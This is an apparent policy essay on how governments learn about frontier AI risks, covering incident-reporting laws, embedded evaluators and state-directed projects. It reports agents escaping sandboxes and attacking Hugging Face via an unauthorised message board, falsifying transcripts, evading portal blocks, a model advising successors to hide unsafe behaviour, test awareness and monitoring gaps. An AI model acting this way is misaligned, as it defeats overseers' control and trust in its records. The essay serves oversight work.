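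OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing past training incidents. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents released in November, the company had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and the news took another nine days to reach senior officials.

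OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after learning of the breach. The next table shows the reporting deadline each law would have set, assuming the law applied and OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August.

| Rule | Time limit | Latest date for a report | Would the breach have qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | Almost certainly not |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Doubtful |
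| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | Almost certainly not |

All three deadlines would have fallen at least two weeks before OpenAI's email, but the breach may not have met the legal definitions of an incident. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which leaves only SB 53's clause on deception. The agent evaded the portal's blocks, but that is different from deceiving OpenAI, and it would be hard to argue that reading aggregate statistics demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The same reasoning excludes the breach in New York and Illinois. In Europe, OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious, or that the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market.

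California has already taken this view of a worse case. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had thought it arguable whether the hack qualified, because the agents had bypassed restrictions OpenAI had placed on them. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair description of the statute, but a planner would surely want to know that an unreleased model had broken out of its test environment and attacked another company.

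These laws send reports to authorities in California, New York, Illinois or the EU, so even a timely report of the breach in Australia would not have gone to the Australian government. California's SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the bodies to which the state may forward a report. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. A simpler rule would require the developer to notify both its own regulator and the organisation whose system its model had entered.

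The second incident happened in the United States. MeriTalk (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete applications for nonimmigrant visas through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. The legal deadlines run from the developer's discovery of an incident, and no date for Anthropic's discovery has emerged. A 15-day limit would have expired by 15 June if the company noticed an application in May, or on 15 September if it noticed nothing until the end of August. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired by 3 June or 3 September in the same two cases.

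Again, none of the state laws would have required the report. Incomplete visa applications cause no serious harm, and an agent that fills in forms on a public website may not have breached any security. The incident is still informative for a planner because agents kept taking unwanted actions on a government website for months. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a definition of an incident that would suit planners better, since it includes events that could have harmed people, property or the environment as well as those that did.

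Voluntary disclosure also worked badly in the Medicare case. On 16 September, six days after its email to Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which appeared to cover the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. A company may well need time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, but that does not justify delaying a private warning to the victim.

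OpenAI has since accepted much of this criticism. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it was better to inform people even when it had only partial information. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the Australian government was considering such a duty.

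### Proposals for a federal duty

The American administration has moved in the same direction, at least in its public statements. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, said in an interview on 17 October that a central priority was to settle how AI companies report incidents and how government and industry respond. He cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, and rejected the idea that a company could blame an autonomous agent: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

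Clayton did not specify which incidents would count, how quickly companies would have to report them, or what the penalty would be. He also said the government should stay informed without holding developers back. The task force's recommendations are due by 1 February 2027, and a binding duty would probably still need new legislation.

OpenAI had published a more detailed plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in June. It proposes that Congress turn the common features of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law and then override state laws on the same risks. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and a company could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Companies would have to publish CAISI's findings and their responses to them.

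The proposal's duty to report critical safety incidents covers only "deployed models". That wording would probably have excluded the Medicare breach, which involved an unreleased model, and the visa applications, which agents submitted during testing. OpenAI moved away from this position after the Hugging Face hack. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That requirement might cover the Medicare breach, if the non-public files counted as confidential, but probably not the visa applications.

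Planners might gain more from another part of OpenAI's plan. It would require periodic independent assessments of internal deployments and of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. CAISI would receive the results, which could show planners trends across several companies.

Khan's (2026) critique, which shares its title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, with OpenAI's plan, argues that the order of events matters most. Congress could override the state laws quickly, but the federal system's evaluation methods and trained assessors would take years to develop, and in the meantime neither system would work. Khan also notes that the evaluation requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed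 its tests.

There is at least broad agreement on incident reporting. Khan notes that both OpenAI's plan and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, include it. But agreement on the principle may not last once legislators have to define an incident. Khan cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

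### Paperwork, secrecy and delay

Critics say reporting duties produce paperwork. SB 53 gives this objection some support, because an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. A company could comply fully and still leave officials unable to judge how serious the event was. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

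Longer reporting forms would help a little. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know about the Hugging Face hack, such as how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen earlier warning signs. Nobody could have put all of these questions on a form beforehand. Arnold and Llerena therefore want regulators to have the power to investigate after a report arrives, and to change the reporting rules as they learn which events matter. The EU's powers to demand information and evaluate models come closest to this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while enabling government to verify their claims, though California so far relies much more on trust than on verification.

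A related problem, according to Khan, is that the developer would decide what to redact from published reports. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from their public documents if they give a reason for each redaction and keep the full version for five years. Khan suggests that they also file the full version confidentially with a regulator, so that someone outside the company can check what was removed.

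The fear of leaks is reasonable. Reports on internal use could expose a company's methods and include details of its safeguards that would help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. An office that collected such reports from every leading developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a delay before sensitive facts become public.

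Confidentiality makes planning harder, because every restriction that protects a company also reduces the number of officials who can use the report. SB 53 probably restricts access to internal-use summaries too tightly. A better rule would keep the summaries out of public records but let the state share them with named federal officials who have the right clearances. Publishing combined figures, as California must do for incidents each year from 2027, also protects companies, but there are so few frontier developers that it may be easy to guess which one an anonymous report describes.

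The objection about delay is hardest to answer for incident reports, which by definition follow the event. Even a report within 24 hours of the creation of a very dangerous model may be too late, because nobody, Barnett argues, could reliably verify that every copy had been deleted. Rapid reporting could also distract a company from stopping a breach, and an early report may contain mistakes. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at once and a full account after the company has dealt with the problem, which also fits the lesson Kwon drew from the Medicare case.

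Duties that begin earlier avoid much of the delay. The European notice can arrive during training, and the American proposal of 2024 would have covered training runs up to six months ahead. But both depend on a computing threshold, and thresholds go out of date. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today might take about 3 × 10^25 next year at the slowest rate, and less than 2 × 10^24 at the fastest. Both figures are below California's threshold, and the second is also below Europe's. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year from 2027, but the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass.

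## The case for evaluators working inside the companies

Incident reports reach officials after something has gone wrong, and pre-release tests begin when a model is nearly finished. Embedded evaluators could start earlier and see more. The argument for them has four steps:

1. Serious risks can arise while a company is training a model or using it internally.
2. Those risks depend on the company's practices as well as on the model.
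3. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
4. An outside test of the final checkpoint will therefore miss some serious risks.

Training can create dangerous behaviour that later becomes hard to detect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes how this could happen with scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. Scheming can increase during reinforcement learning, and the model may then learn to leave it out of its written reasoning or to word it innocently. Testers who could have seen the scheming at a checkpoint midway through training might find no trace of it in the finished model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has published a related finding that GPT-5.6 Sol,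 during training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Internal use of AI models at three companies has already affected outsiders. Besides the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Charnock and colleagues cite one at Meta, which became public in August 2026. A badly configured test environment let one of Meta's models reach the internet and compromise another company's systems.

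How dangerous such a model is depends partly on the software around it. In March 2026, a METR employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring and found that it covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. An agent could escape monitoring by changing one setting. The system also missed the work of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and testing the model alone could not have revealed it.

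Models also increasingly notice when someone is testing them. During one part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which its reasoning mentioned a possible test rose from 2% to more than 20%. This makes good results hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that a new training method had cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the results. UK AISI gives a similar warning about its tests of whether a model will continue an attempt at sabotage. Mythos Preview continued 7% of the time and Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, never did, but a model that recognised the test might have held back. Anthropic's automated tests also failed to detect severe misalignment in a model the company calls Hacker-Opus, which showed a strong tendency to join a simulated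 version of the Hugging Face attack.

Release tests are still useful because they can show that a model is able to write a working cyberattack, unless the model hides the ability. Evaluators also may not always need to be on site, because developers can give outsiders remote access to checkpoints cheaply and without delaying a release. UK AISI has proposed testing at intervals across a model's life, for example when it exceeds the previous state of the art during training, and a remote tester could do this. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends standard access for third parties, along with keeping models' reasoning readable and strengthening safeguards after release. The best reason for working inside the company is that its own systems are part of the risk. A developer could build a copy of them for a remote evaluator, but the originals change constantly and the evaluator could hardly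 verify that the copy was accurate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the reports that OpenAI and two outside research organisations published about the attack on 26 August. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

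Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. They worked in separate sandboxes but shared an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to METR figures cited in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

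The incident happened during internal testing, a stage that most existing channels don't reach. A pre-release tester might have learned that the models were good at hacking, but would not have seen how OpenAI contained and monitored them. Two outside assessments from those weeks illustrate this limit. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI had given METR remote access to the model, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire, none of which would have let it inspect a sandbox. Apollo Research, which studies scheming, dated its assessment of the same model 9 July, when the agents were using their message board. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. These dates don't show that either organisation tested a model that joined the attack, and both could have been right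 about GPT-5.6 Sol without knowing anything about OpenAI's sandboxes.

The 30-day window in the June executive order would not have helped either, because it depends on a planned release. Officials could have learned from Europe's notice about large training runs that a model existed, but not how it behaved. Reporting laws apply after an incident, and California decided that this one fell below its threshold.

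An embedded evaluator would have had a better chance. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved in the attack. The percentage could be accurate and still exclude some of the most dangerous activity. Someone inside OpenAI could have asked which traffic was exempt and noticed that it included agents practising cyberattacks. Many researchers, including Apollo's, believe outsiders working permanently inside the company could have prevented the incident, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

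That is plausible but far from certain. OpenAI's own employees had at least as much access and did not stop the attack. An outsider would have helped only by looking where the employees had not, or by pressing harder for a fix. The logs were also unreliable. METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, and found that agents had used techniques to falsify the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. An evaluator whose contract covered only alignment training might never have examined a cybersecurity test.

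Bringing in investigators after the attack was slow and expensive. They had planned two days on site and needed six, and their AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits. They couldn't question the model involved or examine OpenAI's infrastructure data directly. According to The Decoder, a news site, METR has since called for much deeper access in such investigations, including the ability to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Evaluators already working at OpenAI would at least have had their contracts, laptops and some knowledge of its systems on the day the company discovered the attack.

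### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues define employee-like access by comparison with employees who do similar risk assessments or with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models pursue the aims their developers intend. They identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle beforehand.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment, other areas | Monitoring, limits and alignment at a minimum |
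| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all of these; the developer gives a reason for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | By invitation, on a schedule, after agreed events, or unannounced | On a schedule and after major events, until continuous work is feasible |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
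| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who receives serious findings? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board; government if they fail to deal with a particularly serious problem |

The recommendation that evaluators stay continuously is the most demanding. It rests mainly on the fact that companies keep changing their models, tools and monitoring, so a finding from March may be wrong by May. Other industries have similar arrangements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, federal bank examiners keep a permanent presence at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal meat inspector present. The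 drawback is that few people are qualified to assess frontier models, and those who work permanently at one company have less time for others. Shorter visits would let them cover more companies but leave gaps between evaluations.

Developers reasonably object that someone with a desk in the office will overhear conversations and may learn methods that competitors would pay for. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, logs of what evaluators open, limits on what they take away and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. They argue that an evaluator bound by such rules could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move to a competitor immediately.

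The legal risk is harder to remove. An evaluator's notes can become evidence against the company. A federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As with voluntary incident reports, only developers that cooperate take on this risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest procedures for seeking confidential treatment in court but accept that developers must bear most of the risk, because assessors who couldn't discover anything embarrassing would provide little assurance.

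The paper suggests that evaluators could ask technical staff whether they expect current alignment methods to remain reliable over the next three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready if they don't. These forecasts would be especially useful to a planning body, and testing a finished model can't supply them. Staff would probably be more candid with an evaluator who understood their work than with a visiting official.

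Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has a narrower design. It assesses four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The safeguards would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

This design has the advantage that each claim can turn out to be false and calls for particular evidence. Evaluators can check the claim about incentives against training data and rewards, and the claim about internal use against logs. The claims also depend on one another, since an absence of recorded attempts would mean very little if safeguards couldn't detect the relevant reasoning. Training data can settle some questions that testing can't. TecnoAndroid cites an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a safety organisation, that only someone with access to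 the training data can establish whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down.

Apollo Research argues that an independent assessor can review sensitive material and report only the conclusion, which gives the public some assurance without revealing the company's methods. It adds that outsiders could build expertise on scheming and use it at several developers, but only if outside review of training becomes normal across the industry. When claims are chosen in advance, however, evaluators may miss a danger that none of them covers. Apollo's four claims, for example, would not necessarily lead an evaluator to check whether a sandbox had a leak.

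### From pledges to contracts

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did. Charnock and colleagues describe the offer as ongoing access, with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessment teams. Anthropic could remove sensitive or confidential information from the evaluators' reports, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

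The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the one-page agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, followed on 29 September. Six companies signed it, more than had made the pledges, but they committed to less. An auditor could review a company's controls from documents and a few interviews, without examining a checkpoint.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying these efforts support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and reads this as an apparent retreat from the stronger promise. He still welcomes the agreements because no one forced OpenAI to sign them, and he calls the assessors good choices.

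The four have different jobs. Apollo's work is on subversion, while METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR also has a preliminary agreement to assess the company's monitors. Transluce will examine whether the safety tests OpenAI runs after training are sufficient, and plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results to decide whether to release a model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. METR's main assessment is probably the closest to the September pledge, because METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed access.

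Apollo's agreement shows most clearly how the promise changed. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They can see relevant code, training data and reinforcement learning records, and can query intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. The six can speak only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although Apollo may suggest names. If any other employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

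Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Under a stricter rule for conversations, Apollo can publish something based on what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so.

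An employee would have far more freedom than these assessors do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company dismissed him, says embedded auditing will work only if auditors get the same access as employees instead of being hired for a specific job. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to meet other staff. Apollo itself called the pilot a first step, and says a truly independent assessment would need all the relevant data and records,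 even when a developer was trying to hide something.

The limits on conversation probably matter more than the limits on data. Evaluators can see from logs that a monitor was switched off, but an engineer can tell them that everyone knew and had stopped asking about it. An engineer who must first be on an approved list is less likely to volunteer that.

OpenAI seems to have been the first to turn the September pledges into signed agreements, according to TecnoAndroid, although METR had already worked inside Anthropic in March. METR also lists a 22 September assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership with the company. METR uses that label for remote testing too, so the listing isn't evidence that Anthropic had fulfilled Amodei's pledge ten days after he made it.

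OpenAI had meanwhile hosted a second, less publicised exercise, which began eight days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. They saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff, always with an escort and on devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. This is good evidence that even a small team with limited access can find serious faults.

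### When a finding reaches government

All of these evaluators work for private organisations. A planning body benefits from having them inside the companies only if their findings reach it, which could happen in several ways.

Publication is the simplest way for officials to learn what evaluators find, but it is slow and loses detail. METR and Redwood finished their July and August exercise on 11 August and published on 22 October, 72 days later. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, with redactions covering material the evaluators were not free to disclose. The report on the Hugging Face incident came out 44 days after the attack ended. Officials who relied on publication would have learned about a gap in OpenAI's monitoring about ten weeks after the company did, and without enough detail to judge whether other developers had the same problem.

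Findings could also reach government through the company's legal duties. If an evaluator told OpenAI about an event that met California's definition of a critical safety incident, the company would have discovered it, and the 15-day deadline for reporting it would start. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded assessments could supply evidence for the summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires. However, most of the vulnerabilities METR found would not count as incidents, because nobody had exploited them yet.

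Courts and investigators are another source of information. Around the time of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can uncover a great deal, but it comes far too late for a planner to prepare.

The remaining option, which Charnock and colleagues propose, is for an evaluator to send a largely unredacted report on a particularly serious or unresolved finding directly to a government body. The contract would define how serious a finding must be and which body should receive the report. The evaluator would take this step after a senior employee and the board had failed to deal with the problem. OpenAI's November arrangements provide for the earlier escalation to the board by letting its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the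 board of the OpenAI Foundation, read the full reports and talk to the assessors.

Telling government last makes sense for enforcement, since the company gets a fair chance to fix the fault before anyone with legal powers becomes involved, but it works badly for planning. A planner would want to know that three developers had the same gap in their monitoring, even if all three had fixed it within a week, because that suggests the next developer will have it too. The forecasts about alignment methods would also never qualify for escalation, since they don't describe a failure. A planning body would need a separate, more routine channel, perhaps a confidential quarterly summary to named officials that leaves out trade secrets.

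### Private evaluators, government staff or both

Supporters of private evaluators can also use the argument from trust, and add that employees will probably speak more freely to private evaluators than to officials. Private organisations can also keep specialists through a change of administration, and can publish when officials would prefer them not to. CAISI stopped publishing its findings on government instructions, while METR kept publishing during the same months. The weakness of private evaluation is that it depends on the company's consent. OpenAI chose the assessors, agreed on the questions and decides which employees Apollo may meet, and it could decline to renew any of the agreements.

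The precedents favour government staff. Resident inspectors in nuclear plants, bank examiners and meat inspectors all work for the state, and companies admit them because the law requires it. Government evaluators could also use classified knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. Government testers have shown that they can do difficult technical work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use them, but then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

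But CAISI has since lost staff and has a small budget. Stationing even two people permanently at each of five developers would take ten specialists, in addition to the staff needed to evaluate finished models. Companies might also move sensitive discussions to places where resident government evaluators can't hear them. This could happen with private evaluators too, but the risk is greater when the evaluator's employer can sue.

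A mixed arrangement looks more practical for now. Private teams would do the daily work, government experts would join them for tests that need classified knowledge, and a cleared official would receive the routine summaries and any serious finding the company had left unresolved. The main drawback is some loss of trust, since employees would know that their words might reach the government. Contracts could reduce this by stating exactly what the evaluators pass on and keeping employees' names out of it. The arrangement would eventually need the support of a law, because otherwise the least cooperative developer could stay out of it.

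Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful once companies have let evaluators in. Access does not guarantee reliable evidence, whether the evaluators are private or work for a government. The Hugging Face investigators had access to transcripts, but some were false. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published. If OpenAI redacts the evidence behind one of Apollo's conclusions, readers will have to take that conclusion on trust.

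Evaluators can use their access to produce better evidence by reproducing a behaviour themselves, checking logs against a second source, returning to test whether a fix worked and stating what they could not examine. Planners also need findings they can compare across companies, which four separate assessments of OpenAI will not provide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a better model for that purpose. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire for it about capabilities, internal use and monitoring. Its weakness is that the companies supplied the answers themselves, but embedded evaluators could check them.

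## The case for state direction, and how buying differs from oversight

Under state direction, the government would decide which model to build next, a decision that testing agreements, reporting laws and embedded evaluators all leave to companies. It could run a frontier project with its own staff, or commission one and tell the contractors what to build. Government planners would then no longer have to ask a developer for information, because they and the development team would answer to the same leaders.

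In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the recommendation and describes how a government could organise the work, but takes no position on whether it should.

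The government might not have to buy the companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and make firms accept contracts that national defence requires. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that officials might use the Act to take so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This use relies on a literal reading of the law, which might not hold up without the approval of Congress or the courts.

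### What a chain of command would add

Officials would probably learn about problems sooner. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, every time a model's effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If reports followed the same steps, a 16-fold increase in a year would produce four reports under OpenAI's rule, two under Anthropic's and one under Google DeepMind's.

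The reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate team that estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each stage. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system created in 1959 to send urgent warnings from American agencies to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one. OpenAI, by comparison, waited at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

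The design also puts planners inside the project. A "geopolitics division" would follow rival countries' progress and prepare for events such as the theft of a model's weights, a threat of military action or the discovery of an unacceptable risk. These are ordinary tasks for a planning body, but here the planners would work alongside the engineers who know the model best.

The larger change is that planners could set requirements. A CAISI tester can tell a company that its model is dangerously good at cyberattacks, but a planner in a state project could have the team build a defensive tool first, or stop at a checkpoint until hospitals had patched their software. A company that paused like this might lose customers to a competitor, whereas a single national project would have no domestic competitor, although its leaders might still worry about foreign ones. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes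 giving a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject the training of new models.

Security is another reason for state involvement. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights unless their own government helps them.

Supporters can also make a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote in a February 2026 post that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the post. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, similarly describes a chain of accountability that runs from the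 democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission.

### Power, secrecy and staff

A state project would give one government a very powerful model, the authority to decide how to use it and much of the power to judge whether that use was lawful. Barnett and Scher think a national project that races for control of AI would be unacceptably dangerous. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". As the head of Anthropic, he has a commercial reason to oppose state control. But Hastings-Woodhouse, who has no such interest, also wants a state project to plan for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

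Outside checks would weaken too. Customers, independent researchers and rival companies now find some of the faults in frontier models, and secrecy would make much of that work impossible. The officials who needed the project to succeed would also control most of the evidence about its safety. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to replace the missing checks with internal auditors, stronger protection for whistleblowers and a dissent channel in which a representative argues an anonymous employee's case. The need for these measures suggests that bad news doesn't reliably travel up a chain of command, where engineers may fear a general as much as companies fear a regulator.

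The courts would offer limited help. NSPM-11 forbids the national security agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. But by its terms it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a person harmed by a violation would have to rely on another law.

The government is also short of people. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that CISA, the cybersecurity agency, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. Horizon places technical specialists in government, so it has an interest in describing a shortage, but CAISI has also lost staff. The Department of Energy's laboratories are an exception, with a large scientific workforce and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and they were the first to host frontier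 models in classified settings. Even so, the new AI test range that NSPM-11 calls for depends on money from Congress. Compelling companies to work for the state would bring in their engineers and computers, but the engineers could resign.

The government could get much of the information it needs without ownership, because a statute or a contract could require a report every time effective compute doubled. Only an owner can change the aims of the work without the developer's consent, and that power also creates the greatest danger of abuse.

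Current American policy stops well short of a state project. NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The government is therefore mainly a buyer, and it has long experience buying weapons.

### How a state learns about a weapon it buys

When the Pentagon commissions a new missile, military staff first write down the range, accuracy and reliability they need, and these requirements become specifications in the contract. Planners therefore know roughly what the weapon should do years before it exists.

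Milestone reviews show planners whether a weapon is on schedule. A large programme traditionally needs separate approvals to mature the technology, begin full engineering development and start production. Before each approval, officials examine test results and cost estimates, and can withhold money for the next stage. A planner who expected a missile in 2030 can learn in 2027 that it will be two years late.

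Government representatives, many of them from the Defense Contract Management Agency, also monitor work in the manufacturer's plant. Standard contract terms let them inspect and test goods during manufacture, so they can spot a faulty part before it is built into a missile. They are the nearest equivalent in procurement to embedded evaluators, except that they work for the customer and check the product against a specification.

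Audit rights cover the manufacturer's costs. Where competition doesn't set the price, the manufacturer usually has to certify that its cost data are accurate, complete and current, and government auditors can examine the records behind them. Audits can also reveal technical problems, because repeated tests and redesigns raise costs.

Finally, the government acquires rights to technical data, such as drawings, test results and software. These rights let it repair the missile or have another company make it. Their extent depends largely on who paid for the development. The government can normally use the data for any purpose if it paid for all of the development, but its rights are much narrower if the manufacturer paid.

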